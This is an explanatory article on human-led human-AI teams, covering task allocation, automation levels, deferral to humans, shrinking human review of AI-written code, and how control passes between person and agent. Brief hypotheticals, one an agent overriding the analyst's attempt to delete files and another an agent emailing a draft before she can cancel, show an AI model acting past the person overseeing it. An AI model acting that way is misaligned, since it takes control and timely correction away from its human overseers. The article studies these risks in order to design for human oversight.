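# Human-led human-AI teams: dividing tasks, keeping situation awareness, and trust and control

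## What a human-AI team is, and what it means for a person to lead it

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that work interdependently toward a common goal. Researchers also use the terms "human-autonomy teaming" and "human-AI collaboration", which differ slightly in meaning. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces most of the research to military tasks such as target identification and navigation, and describes newer work on self-driving cars, air traffic management, factories and farming. A team is *human-led* when people set its goals and can approve, change or stop what the AI does.

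In an invented example, an analyst in a city transport office has one week to explain why fewer passengers ride twelve of its bus routes. She works with an AI agent, software that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own intermediate actions. On Monday she sets the question. The agent gathers the ticket records, cleans them and fits statistical models, while she telephones the depots and decides which explanations are worth a day's work. On Tuesday the agent finds a sharp dip in March that the ticket data can't explain. She learns from a depot that drivers went on strike, but she can't tell whether the strike accounts for the whole dip until the agent reruns the numbers. She leads the team because she can reject a model, reword the task or halt a run at any point.

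*Function allocation* is deciding who does which task, here that the agent does the modeling and the analyst makes the phone calls. The *level of automation* is how much of a given task the agent does without her, and it can change during the week. In *adaptable automation*, the person changes the level, as when the analyst lets the agent run overnight without asking for approvals. In *adaptive automation*, the software changes the level, for example by raising it when she stops answering its questions. The office hopes for *complementarity*, a better report than either the analyst or the agent would have produced alone, but forming a team doesn't guarantee it.

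### What separates a team from a person with software

O'Neill and colleagues, in a 2022 review of the experimental literature that Gao and colleagues draw on, set three conditions for a human-AI team:

- The agent makes a considerable share of its decisions independently, and its human teammates regard it as an independent entity.
- Its role and the human roles are interdependent.
- The team has at least one human and at least one agent.

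The independence condition depends on both how much the software decides on its own and how people treat it. An agent would fail the condition if everyone in the transport office treated it as an advanced search tool, however much it decided alone.

Members of a team must be interdependent. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the American scientific academies on military uses of AI, gives the example of an infantry soldier who relies heavily on a map and a helmet, neither of which is a teammate. Several people also don't form a team if each reports separately to the same officer and receives separate orders. The committee distinguishes autonomy from intelligence, and asks what any system is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. A spacecraft that shuts itself down when its sensors detect a fault is highly autonomous in protecting itself,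 but it isn't intelligent.

Other definitions set different requirements. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), in *AI-teaming*, accept an agent as a team member if it partly governs its own decisions, adaptation or communication. The 2023 scoping review *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* describes a stricter usage, which reserves "teaming" for the most interdependent collaboration and adds social bonding to the definition. The choice of definition determines which experiments count as evidence about human-AI teams. Schmutz and colleagues think that many of the AI "team members" in published experiments are really tools, in which case some findings about human-AI teams are actually about people using software.

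### The ten levels, and whether control falls as automation rises

The usual scale for how much a machine does comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). O'Neill and colleagues later assigned degrees of autonomy to the scale's ten levels.

| Level | What the computer does | Agent's autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything | None |
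| 2 | Lists all the options | None |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | None |
| 4 | Suggests one option | None |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Partial |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Partial |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | High |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | High |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | High |
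| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | High |

A system at levels 1 to 4 would therefore fail O'Neill's test of independence. The 2022 experiment *Teammates Instead of Tools* illustrates four of the levels. Each participant worked under all four in turn while monitoring four software agents that searched for targets. At level 1, the agents detected objects and the person identified them. At level 4, the agents also suggested what each object was. At level 5, they marked the object and the person confirmed or changed the mark. At level 7, the mark stood unless the person chose to review it. The experimenters labelled level 7 "veto", although the veto belongs to level 6 on the original scale, so it helps to check what a study's labels mean before comparing it with another.

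Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions, so a design can score high on both, and he argues that such designs raise human performance. He disputes the idea of a single scale on which more automation means less human control. A modern camera, for example, sets focus and exposure by itself, but the photographer still chooses the picture and can override either setting. An airbag is highly automatic and leaves its owner no control because no one could react fast enough. A bicycle gives its rider full control with hardly any automation. Shneiderman allows that some situations call for full human control or full computer control, but he warns against an excess of either. Gao and colleagues report that in his later book he calls the one-dimensional view oversimplified, outdated and potentially dangerous.

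The ladder's trade-off between human and AI control is real for one decision at one moment, since the agent either waits for the analyst's approval before it deletes a record or doesn't. The trade-off is much weaker for a whole job. The agent can clean a million records at level 7 while the analyst keeps full control of the question, can inspect what the agent deleted and can restore it. The National Academies committee defends the ladder on related grounds, saying that Sheridan's terms began as general descriptions and that later readers wrongly took them to imply a conflict between human and AI control. In what Sheridan called supervisory control, the person sets the goals, watches for trouble and steps in when something goes wrong. Similarly, a 2012 US Department of Defense policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean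 that people decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon without controlling it in real time.

### The human-led model

A person can therefore lead without approving every step. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a chapter in the same handbook as Gao and colleagues' work, calls for safeguards that let operators set goals, make final decisions and intervene when necessary, especially when the stakes are high. Gao and colleagues use research on leadership in human teams to turn this principle into a model.

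They take the rule that people keep ultimate control over what the AI does, particularly in strategic and ethical matters, from *vertical leadership*, in which someone at the top holds formal authority. The idea that decisions and planning should go to whichever party has the comparative advantage at the time comes from *shared leadership*, in which members take turns leading according to expertise. They speak of "shared responsibilities" rather than AI leadership because, in their view, AI lacks the intentions, ethical judgement and grasp of the whole that leading requires, and because cultures differ in how readily they accept shared leadership. Their aim that AI should strengthen people and not replace them comes from *transformational leadership*, in which a leader develops the abilities of others.

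These pieces fit into a loop. The person and the AI observe the same world, and each forms a *mental model* of it, an internal picture of how things work and what will probably happen next. Each model guides action, which changes the world. The analyst has authority at the point of action, where she can block or reverse what the agent does. How well the AI supports her depends on how closely its model matches hers, including her values. Between forming a model and acting, they share responsibility for planning and deciding. In the bus project, the agent would choose the statistical method, while the analyst would judge whether a depot manager's story is credible and make the final decision about what the city council reads. Ideally, she would also learn more about seasonal adjustment during the week.

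Parts of the model are in tension with each other. The same chapter endorses an "AI first" approach to dividing work, in which people receive only the tasks that the agents can't complete. This is hard to reconcile with allocation by comparative advantage, since a person may be much better at a task that the agents can complete. The chapter also includes an earlier model by Gao and colleagues, in which "control locks" can restrain the human as well as the AI when either one's control endangers the task or basic values such as safety. With such locks, humans keep full final authority only if one counts the people who designed the locks.

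The chapter also describes people as orchestrators, who coordinate several AI systems and decide when to use each. In a human-subject experiment, however, *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) found that people did poorly at choosing from a set of assisting agents, and that a formal method of orchestration improved their performance. One experiment doesn't refute the idea, but it is evidence against assuming that the person in charge is also the best judge of which system to use.

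The chapter's evidence for human leadership is weak. Three of the studies it cites for the benefits of audits, accountability rules and clear boundaries of authority are missing from its reference list. For the claim that equal roles undermine human agency, it cites an article titled *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience*. The National Academies report gives better reasons. It describes human leadership as generally accepted in the field on ethical grounds, because people bear legal and moral responsibility for their actions, and on practical grounds, because they work more effectively when they are highly engaged.

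The practical reason for human leadership depends on experimental evidence, but the ethical reason does not. "Human-led" is a design norm for how people ought to arrange the work, and its effects on accuracy, attention and trust each have to be tested. Gao and colleagues list human leadership among the underexplored topics and ask for ways to measure its effectiveness.

A little arithmetic shows what is at stake in the last word. Suppose the agent gets a share *a* of its judgements right, and the analyst reviews all of them, corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns a share *s* of the right ones. The team's accuracy is then

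*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*,

so her review helps only if (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *as*. Take an agent that is right 90 times in 100. If she fixes six of its ten errors and spoils three of its correct answers, the team scores 93. If she spoils eight, it scores 88, and the office would have done better to leave the agent alone. The better the agent, the fewer mistaken overrides the team can afford. That isn't an argument against giving her the authority, which may be right on ethical grounds anyway, but it does make her skill in using it the crux of the practical case.

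### Tool or teammate

Some researchers want a less hierarchical relationship between people and AI. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, argue that AI will reach its full potential only if it has enough "teaming intelligence" to work well with people, and that the need for collaborative skill grows as the technology becomes more intelligent. Gao and colleagues cite them for a stronger proposal, that people and AI should share authority over the allocation of tasks more equally. This could help, because when only the person can change the allocation, she has one more job to do, and Gao and colleagues concede that she may choose badly because she is careless or distracted. If the agent fails to locate a fifth of the bus stops on Wednesday night, the project benefits if the software hands those stops to the analyst without waiting for her to ask. But she is still responsible for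 the report. If the agent proposed a new division of work and she made the decision, the team would get much of the benefit, except when she is too busy to respond.

Shneiderman objects to calling AI systems "teammates". According to the National Academies committee, he argues that the word raises expectations that designers may not be able to meet, and that names such as "supertools" or "active appliances" would make it clearer that the system serves human goals. The committee acknowledges that current systems fall well short of a good teammate but keeps the metaphor because it directs attention to coordination and mutual back-up. In its view, calling something a team member does not imply equal ability, responsibility or authority. It points out that armed forces have long worked with animals. It also cites the response to the 2021 condominium collapse in Surfside, Florida, where people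 worked with search dogs and drones, and no one supposed that the dogs had the same authority as the rescuers.

Greta Ontrup, Magdalena Wischnewski and eight colleagues argue in *Beyond the Dichotomy of Tool vs. Teammate* (2026) that much of this dispute comes from treating separate questions as one. They ask what an AI system does and how independently it operates, how people experience it, and what role and responsibilities it should have, and they argue that answering one doesn't settle the others. The bus agent may do the work of a junior colleague, and the analyst may catch herself saying "we", but the agent still can't answer to the council for a mistake. The paper is conceptual and has no new experiments. RC Trust, the researchers' German research centre, summarises it in a news item, *Tool or Team-Mate?*

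Existing studies suggest that how people experience a team can differ from how it functions. Schmutz and colleagues describe interviews by Musick and colleagues with people who had worked in all-human teams or in teams that they believed included an AI. Those in the second group complained that communicating with the AI was difficult and that it hindered a common understanding of the task. Humans had played the AI's part throughout, so the complaints came from what people believed about their teammate. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, reports that people tend to see AI as a subordinate and often find work with it less meaningful than work with another person. What people say about an AI system may be an unreliable guide too. In *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*, Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025) found in workshops that it often differs from how they deal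 with the system.

Johnson and Vera's claim about collaborative skill is compatible with human leadership because it concerns what the software can do. Shneiderman worries mostly about what the label leads people to expect. The real disagreement is over who may reassign the work.

### Awareness, trust and control

Whether a person can use her authority depends partly on what she knows. *Situation awareness*, which Endsley introduced as a concept in 1988, has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. On Wednesday the analyst notices that the agent has dropped 300 records, works out that they all come from the two newest routes, and foresees that Friday's draft will understate ridership there. If she had clicked "approve" since Monday without reading, she would be *out of the loop* by Wednesday, meaning that she had stopped following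 the work and couldn't readily take it over. *Transparency* is what the AI shows about its actions, reasons, expected results and uncertainty. For instance, the agent could note that it dropped the records because they lacked a stop number, and estimate how far this could shift the totals.

*Trust* is an attitude. Gao and colleagues use Lee and See's 2004 definition, by which a person trusts a machine when she believes it will help her reach her goals in a situation of uncertainty or vulnerability. The analyst trusts the agent if she expects its model of the strike to hold up in front of the council. *Reliance* is behaviour. She may doubt the agent's summaries of passenger complaints but still use them because the deadline is an hour away. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the AI is at each task. For example, she accepts the agent's arithmetic, which has passed every check,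 but questions its guesses about passengers' motives, which have often been wrong.

*Controllability* is how far a person can direct, correct or stop the AI in time to matter. The National Academies report quotes a NATO working group's conditions for meaningful control. The person needs freedom of choice, a way to affect the system's behaviour, enough time to do so, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict both the system's behaviour and the effects of the environment. If the agent emails its draft to the council two seconds after announcing that it will, the analyst has little controllability even with a cancel button, because she has too little time to use it.

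*Felt control* is the leader's sense of being in control. Gao and colleagues say that people need to keep this sense, and they list the power to override the AI as one way to secure it. But a person can have the feeling without the power, or the power without the feeling. An analyst may feel in charge because she pressed "pause", when the button froze only the progress display and the agent is still working. Another may feel helpless because her screen doesn't show that her instructions take effect at once.

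## Deciding which tasks go to the person and which to the AI

The analyst and her agent used common sense to divide the bus project, so the agent handled the ticket data and she made the phone calls. Engineers and psychologists have looked for more systematic ways to divide work since at least 1951. Their methods split it more and more finely, from assigning work by broad kinds of ability to assigning single cases. Finer divisions make better use of each party's strengths, but they require someone to know which party is likely to get each piece right.

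### Fitts's list and the stages of a task

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that included a list of what people and machines each do better. On the list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling the relevant fact at the right moment, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement, while machines are better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating and deducing, holding information briefly before erasing it, and doing many things at once.

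To use the list, a designer writes down the functions a job requires, matches each one to an ability, and gives it to whichever side has more of that ability. The result is a fixed assignment of whole functions. In the bus project, the agent would get the calculations and the analyst would get anything that calls for judgement. This is a reasonable first draft, but it leaves out the work that the division creates, such as telling the agent which records matter and checking what it returns.

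According to the National Academies committee, critics of levels of automation similarly object that such scales fix the allocation of tasks and treat people and machines as interchangeable parts. The researchers Kaber and Endsley reply that levels can and do change over time, and that the scales give a definite meaning to vague words like "semi-autonomous". Their reply seems right, but a scale only describes an allocation, and a designer still needs a way to choose one.

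In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed dividing a function into four stages and choosing a separate level of automation for each. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. The designer proposes a level for each stage and considers how it would affect the person's workload, situation awareness, vigilance and skills. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be, and revises the levels.

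For the March dip in ridership, the agent might gather and analyse the ticket records with almost no help, but only suggest which explanation to pursue and have no power to send the findings to the council. A single number on the ten-level ladder would not show these differences, which matter because later research found that the effects of automation depend on which stage is automated. The National Academies committee concludes that AI is most useful, and least likely to leave people out of the loop, when it helps them understand events. That risk is greatest when an AI takes over an entire function, from collecting the data to acting on it.

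### Who can do, support or check each step

The stages don't specify how the two parties will help each other. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues developed *interdependence analysis* to work this out, originally for people working with robots. The designer breaks the job into steps and lists the abilities each step requires. For each step, the designer then rates whether each party can do all of it reliably, can do all of it but not fully reliably, can contribute but needs help, or can't do it. The designer also rates whether the other party's help would be impossible, essential, or useful for making the work faster or more reliable.

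Here is a simplified version for the bus project.

| Step | Agent | Analyst | What they need from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the ticket records | Can do it, but sometimes drops valid records | Too slow to do it by hand, but can check a sample | A list of dropped records with reasons |
| Find when ridership fell | Can do it reliably | Can check the date against the office calendar | A chart that she can read |
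| Find out why it fell | Can't question the depots, but can suggest dates to ask about | Can do it, but may forget a depot | Her notes, in a form that the agent can use |
| Estimate the strike's share of the dip | Can do it once it has the strike dates | Can supply the dates and judge the result | A way to rerun the model with her dates |

The last column, the method's main product, shows what each party must be able to see, predict and direct in the other's work. A designer following Fitts's list would give the strike estimate to the machine because it is a calculation, and the office might not discover until Thursday that the agent had no strike dates. The table also shows which tasks have a back-up. Questioning the depots has none, because only the analyst can do it.

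The committee calls this line of work promising and says that designers have few methods for analysing human-machine interaction in such detail. The approach's main weakness is that the ratings come from the designers' judgement. If they wrongly believe that the agent cleans records reliably, the table will contain the same mistake.

How the leader assigns the steps may also matter. In an experiment for a 2019 doctoral dissertation, 24 people each controlled several simulated unmanned vehicles defending a base. Some had a human teammate and others had a software one, and every participant worked under two arrangements. In the operator-driven arrangement, which resembles traditional supervisory control, the operator directed the teammate's tasks. In the role-driven arrangement, tasks were divided according to each party's role. Each participant completed four 30-minute trials that included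 simpler and more complex missions.

The role-driven teams did better on every measure of team performance, and their operators had a lower workload. Performance didn't differ between human and software teammates, although teams of two people communicated more and participants rated a human teammate as more reliable and trustworthy. I would not read much into that lack of difference, because the comparison split 24 people into two groups and could easily have missed a modest effect. The result on roles is firmer, since every participant tried both arrangements. It suggests that a leader shouldn't have to hand out every task, but it is compatible with human leadership, because the leader can set the roles beforehand and keep the power to change them.

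### Learning to defer

Dividing work by steps treats all the cases within a step alike. If the analyst and the agent are sorting 100 passenger complaints by cause, "sorting complaints" is one step, but some complaints are much harder to sort than others. *Learning to defer*, a machine-learning approach that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel named in 2018, divides the work case by case. The system trains on past cases, each with the correct answer and a person's answer. From these it learns how to answer and which cases the person would probably handle better. It then either answers each new case or passes it to the person.

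Let *a*(*x*) be the probability that the AI gets case *x* right, and *h*(*x*) the probability that the person does. The AI should defer when

*h*(*x*) − *k* > *a*(*x*),

where *k* is the cost of the person's time, measured in the same units as accuracy. If her time costs nothing, *k* is zero and every case goes to whoever is more likely to be right.

The difficult quantity is *h*(*x*), because estimating it takes a large record of one person's answers, and she may be better at the task by next year. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, used a simpler rule that replaces *h*(*x*) with a single number *H*, the average accuracy of people on the task. If *s*(*x*) is the AI's own confidence in its best answer, it defers when

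*s*(*x*) < *H*.

This version requires the AI's confidence to be accurate, because an AI that is confidently wrong will keep cases it should pass to a person. It does not require information about which cases people find hard.

The invented complaints show how much routing can gain. Suppose that 70 of the 100 are routine, such as a late bus, and 30 are unusual. The agent gets 95% of the routine ones right and the analyst 88%. On the unusual ones the agent gets 60% right and the analyst 80%. The expected numbers of correct answers are:

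- agent alone: 0.95 × 70 + 0.60 × 30 = 84.5
- analyst alone: 0.88 × 70 + 0.80 × 30 = 85.6
- perfect routing by type: 0.95 × 70 + 0.80 × 30 = 90.5

Working alone, the two are almost equally good, but sending each type to the right party adds about five correct answers. Every misrouted routine complaint costs 0.07 of a correct answer, and every misrouted unusual one costs 0.20. If a share *m* of each type goes to the wrong party, the team gets

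90.5 − (0.07 × 70 + 0.20 × 30)*m* = 90.5 − 10.9*m*.

This falls to the analyst's own score of 85.6 when *m* is about 0.45. Above that rate of misrouting, the office would get more answers right by giving her all the complaints, but she would have to read 100 instead of the 48 she reads at the break-even point. Tossing a coin for each complaint gives 85.05, slightly worse than the analyst alone.

### Why people route badly

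People are poor at deciding which cases to delegate to an AI, at least when the cases are pictures. Fügener and colleagues recruited 449 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant classified 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals, choosing among ten possible classes for each. Some worked alone, while others could delegate photographs to an image-recognition network whose overall accuracy they knew but whose answers they didn't see. Participants earned five cents for each correct answer, whether it came from them or the AI.

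| Who classified the images | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Upper limit, if every image went to a party that got it right | 89.9% |

Being able to delegate raised people's accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant, and they still did worse than the AI alone. When the AI delegated instead, accuracy came close to the upper limit, and only three of the 146 pairs scored below the AI alone. But the researchers calculated this result afterwards from people who had classified all 100 images, using their answers wherever the AI's confidence fell below 0.717, the average accuracy of people alone. Nobody actually spent an hour classifying only the images the AI was less confident about, which might have made people more attentive or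 more tired.

Participants' choices about which images to delegate explain some of the gap. Among images that at least 70% of people could classify, participants rightly delegated the harder ones more often. But among images that fewer than 70% could classify, where delegation mattered most, their choices were unrelated to difficulty.

This might be because people didn't know a good rule, didn't want to use the AI, or didn't know which images they were getting wrong. A second study, with 453 participants, tried to separate these explanations. Everyone rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as it liked, another was advised to delegate every image they rated below 4, and for the third group the software applied that rule automatically. The advice raised the share of delegated images from 13% to 34%, so people were willing to use the AI. Accuracy rose only slightly,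 from 74.8% to 76.7% with the advice and 77.5% with the automatic rule. Neither was better than leaving everything to the AI.

The remaining explanation is what the researchers call a lack of *metaknowledge*, the ability to judge what one does and doesn't know. Participants' certainty tracked difficulty among the easy images but not among the hard ones. In the journal version, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) describe this as an unconscious trait that limits how well people can work with AI. But participants had some metaknowledge. In the group that could delegate freely, people were right about 43% of the images they kept and rated 1, and about 87% of those they kept and rated 4. They knew roughly when they were guessing, but not well enough to pick out the hard images they would get wrong.

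Feedback didn't help either. In another experiment, participants who saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every image delegated 12.4% of the images, against 12.0% for those who saw neither, and were no more accurate. Both groups were about 54% accurate, much worse than the earlier participants, which the paper connects with a general decline in Mechanical Turk work during the pandemic. All these participants were untrained, but experts may not know their limits any better. The paper cites research in which training improved metaknowledge very little, and in which experts sometimes had less of it than beginners.

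If the analyst resembled these participants, she might place all the routine complaints correctly and divide the unusual ones at random. The team would then get 87.5 right, about two more than she gets alone and three fewer than with perfect routing. The natural remedy is to let the software do the routing, but Fügener and colleagues acknowledge that people then lose some control. In a human-led team, she can limit the loss by setting the confidence threshold herself, reading a sample of the complaints the agent keeps, and taking back any she wants. The remedy also depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. The network in the experiment had an average confidence of 76.9% and got 77% of the images right, but an office would need to check whether its own software does as well.

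### Setting goals and reviewing the results

Some of the most ambitious uses of AI in 2026 divide the work more crudely. People set the goal, the AI does the work, and people review it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) defines its "automated research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, each of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says that it has reached this goal by its own measurements, and that "people still set our research priorities". This divides the work by scope, since people choose the questions and the AI carries out the tasks. People still have to turn a priority into a well-defined task and judge the results.

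Judging the AI's work takes time, and the best evidence on whether people find that time comes from software development. Developers usually submit a change to a program as a *pull request*, which a colleague can read, comment on and approve before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

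The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for work it attributes to AI. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
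| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but human review didn't keep pace with the growing total. If the shares and the volumes refer to roughly the same starting period, and the starting total is set to 1, the number of pull requests with a human review more than doubled, from 0.89 to about 2.1 (0.68 × 3.1), while the number without one rose about ninefold, from 0.11 to 0.99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and met the extra demand by approving twice as many without comment, which suggests that careful attention was scarce and the company rationed it.

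It is unclear whether the thinner review did any harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and don't measure how easy the code will be to maintain. The company chose which changes to label as AI-written, and developers chose when to start using AI, so neither choice was random. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, which makes it a favourable case for productivity and perhaps an extreme one for the load on reviewers.

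*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers some similar evidence from outside the company. It examined public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, and counted a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", contributors with especially strong signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Ordinary use of AI may therefore have little effect on how often people review code, but review may start to decline when one person submits the output of many agents.

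Reviewers are adapting by using AI to review. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review of it. A quarter had used it to decide which changes within a pull request deserved their attention, and 13% to decide which pull requests did. This brings back the deferral problem, because the AI now helps to choose what the person looks at. A reviewer who trusts that choice will miss an error in a change that the AI ranked as unimportant. However, 89% said that they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid.

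He and colleagues recommend that companies plan for reviewing capacity as they do for writing capacity, and decide in advance which changes may go through without a person reviewing them. The company in their study had not made such a decision, so workload largely determined its division of labour.

### Why a fixed allocation dates

Fitts compared people with the machines of his day and listed pattern recognition as a human strength. By the time of the image experiment, an AI was more accurate than the average participant at recognising photographs, but designers following Fitts's list would still have given the whole task to people.

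Teams may need to reassign tasks more often now because AI agents are improving quickly. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the research organisation METR that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Lou and colleagues argue that teams need both *role specification*, meaning clear assignments that everyone understands, and *role fluidity*, the freedom to exchange roles as conditions change. The two conflict to some extent, because an assignment that changes every month is hard to learn.

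A good allocation can become a bad one when the model improves, as the complaints example shows. Suppose an update raises the agent's accuracy on unusual complaints from 60% to 75%, and nothing else changes. Sending those complaints to the analyst is still right, but perfect routing now beats the agent alone by only 1.5 correct answers per 100 complaints (90.5 against 89.0), and that advantage disappears when about 23% of the complaints go to the wrong party. A router that was accurate enough before the update may therefore do harm after it. If the next update raises the agent's accuracy on unusual complaints to 85%, the agent alone gets 92 right, and still sending those complaints to the analyst produces 1.5 fewer correct answers per 100 and takes up the analyst's time.

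Allocations can also go out of date because the work has changed. When Fügener and colleagues repeated their experiment with blurrier images, the AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, while people alone scored 48%. Letting the AI delegate still improved accuracy by about nine points over the AI alone, but the best confidence threshold for delegating fell from near 0.717 to 0.50. Results also differ between settings, so "writing code" is too broad a category to assign once for the whole company. In He and colleagues' study, starting to use AI went with about 44% more pull requests in code repositories created since 2022, but 12% more in older ones, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from no gain.

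Some tasks should stay with the person however accurate the AI is. The analyst, for example, decides what the council reads because she has to answer for it. To divide the other tasks, the office needs up-to-date measurements of accuracy. Every month, it could have the analyst and the agent sort the same random sample of complaints, then compare their answers with the causes it later confirms. But a small sample gives imprecise estimates. With 30 unusual complaints, an observed accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the office could hardly tell an agent that gets 60% right from one that gets 75%. Four times as many complaints would halve the standard error, but collecting them could take months, and by then the agent may be running on a different model.

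## Passing control back and forth during a shared task

Even an up-to-date division of tasks can fail while the work is under way. On Tuesday the agent is responsible for the ticket records, and the analyst plans to leave it alone until evening. At three o'clock the agent reaches files from an old ticket machine that it can't read. One of them has to notice the problem, and the analyst has to take over the work.

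How a person and an agent pass control back and forth depends on how they share the work. Under *split control*, each has a separate subtask, as when the agent cleans records while the analyst phones depots. Passing control then means reassigning a subtask. Under *shared control*, both act on the same subtask, as when they edit one chart together or when a driver and a lane-keeping system both turn the steering wheel. Passing control then means changing whose input prevails when the two conflict.

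There are four kinds of transfer, depending on who starts it and who ends up in control.

| Transfer | Who starts it | Who ends up in control | In the bus project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | Person | AI | The analyst tells the agent to finish the chart she began |
| Takeover | AI | Person | The agent can't read the old files and asks her to deal with them |
| Human override | Person | Person | She halts a model run and chooses another method |
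| AI override | AI | AI | The agent blocks her attempt to delete the original ticket files |

Researchers use these words differently. Some call it a "handover" when a car returns control to its driver, so it helps to check both columns. A takeover also requires the person to be ready, and someone who is out of the loop may not take over in time.

An AI override locks the analyst out of control, so it is compatible with human leadership only if she, or someone she can reach, can lift it. Gao and colleagues want the system to monitor the person's state and the situation to find the best moments to switch control, while the person keeps the final decision in emergencies. But an emergency may leave her very little time to decide.

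### Who judges first

Two parties can also share a single decision, in which case the order in which they give their views matters. In a 2025 taxonomy that Gao and colleagues draw on, Gomez and colleagues distinguish seven patterns of interaction between people and AI systems that help them decide. One is delegation, and the table applies the other six to the question of whether the strike caused the March dip.

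| Pattern | What happens | Who judges first |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | The agent says that the strike caused most of the dip, and the analyst accepts or rejects this | AI |
| AI-follow | She records her own answer, sees the agent's, and may revise hers | Person |
| Secondary assistance | The agent shows how far ridership fell in earlier strikes, and she draws the conclusion | Person, since the agent gives no answer |
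| Request-driven | She works alone and asks for the agent's answer if she wants it | Usually the person |
| AI-guided dialogue | The agent asks her which depots closed and when, then gives an answer | AI |
| User-guided adjustment | The agent gives an estimate, and she changes the strike dates and sees how it moves | AI |

Only AI-follow requires the human to commit to an answer before seeing the agent's. In the request-driven pattern, she could ask for the agent's answer before thinking about the question at all.

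*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reviews research finding that people who see the AI's recommendation first (AI-first) decide faster, feel more confident, and rate the AI as more practical. People who make a provisional decision first (AI-follow) are less likely to follow the AI when it is wrong. The office might therefore use AI-first for routine complaints, where a mistake would do little harm, and AI-follow for the cause of the dip. She has the final say in both orders, so guaranteeing her that doesn't determine how much the agent influences her.

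### Who changes the level of automation

With adaptable automation, the analyst may change the level because she is busy, has lost confidence in the agent or wants to do a task herself. With adaptive automation, the software changes the level in response to something it can measure or infer, such as its own confidence, an urgent event or her workload.

Both approaches have drawbacks. Adaptable automation gives her an extra decision to make, often when she has the least attention to spare. Adaptive automation makes that decision for her but can surprise her. If the agent stops asking for approval because it infers that she is overloaded, she may think it is still waiting for her. The agent may also be wrong, for instance if she stopped answering because she disagreed.

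Calhoun favors adaptable over adaptive automation in the title of a 2022 review, *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*. Gao and colleagues cite the review but recommend combining the two. A direct comparison would give people the same task and agent, and vary only who changes the level. The studies below are less direct. One compares an adaptive agent with agents whose levels are fixed, and others observe what people do when they can switch levels themselves.

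### An agent that adjusts its own autonomy

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) tested adaptive automation in a simulated office, where a person and a software agent processed boxes of documents and books. Only the person could pick up documents and only the agent could pick up their labels, so neither could finish alone. Either could answer the doorbell when a delivery arrived, but the person had a limited field of view and could miss it.

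The researchers built four agents with fixed levels of autonomy. When something called for a change of task, the agent with no autonomy waited for a command, the low-autonomy agent asked what to do, the moderate-autonomy agent suggested an action and waited, and the high-autonomy agent acted and then informed the person. A fifth agent moved between these levels using rules based on how confident it was, how serious a failure would be, what the person seemed to be doing, whether it or the person was better at the task, and whether the change would require the person to do something different. For example, it brought a blue label if it was confident that the person needed one, and asked if it wasn't.

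Fifty people took part, ten with each agent, and each completed three trials of eight minutes.

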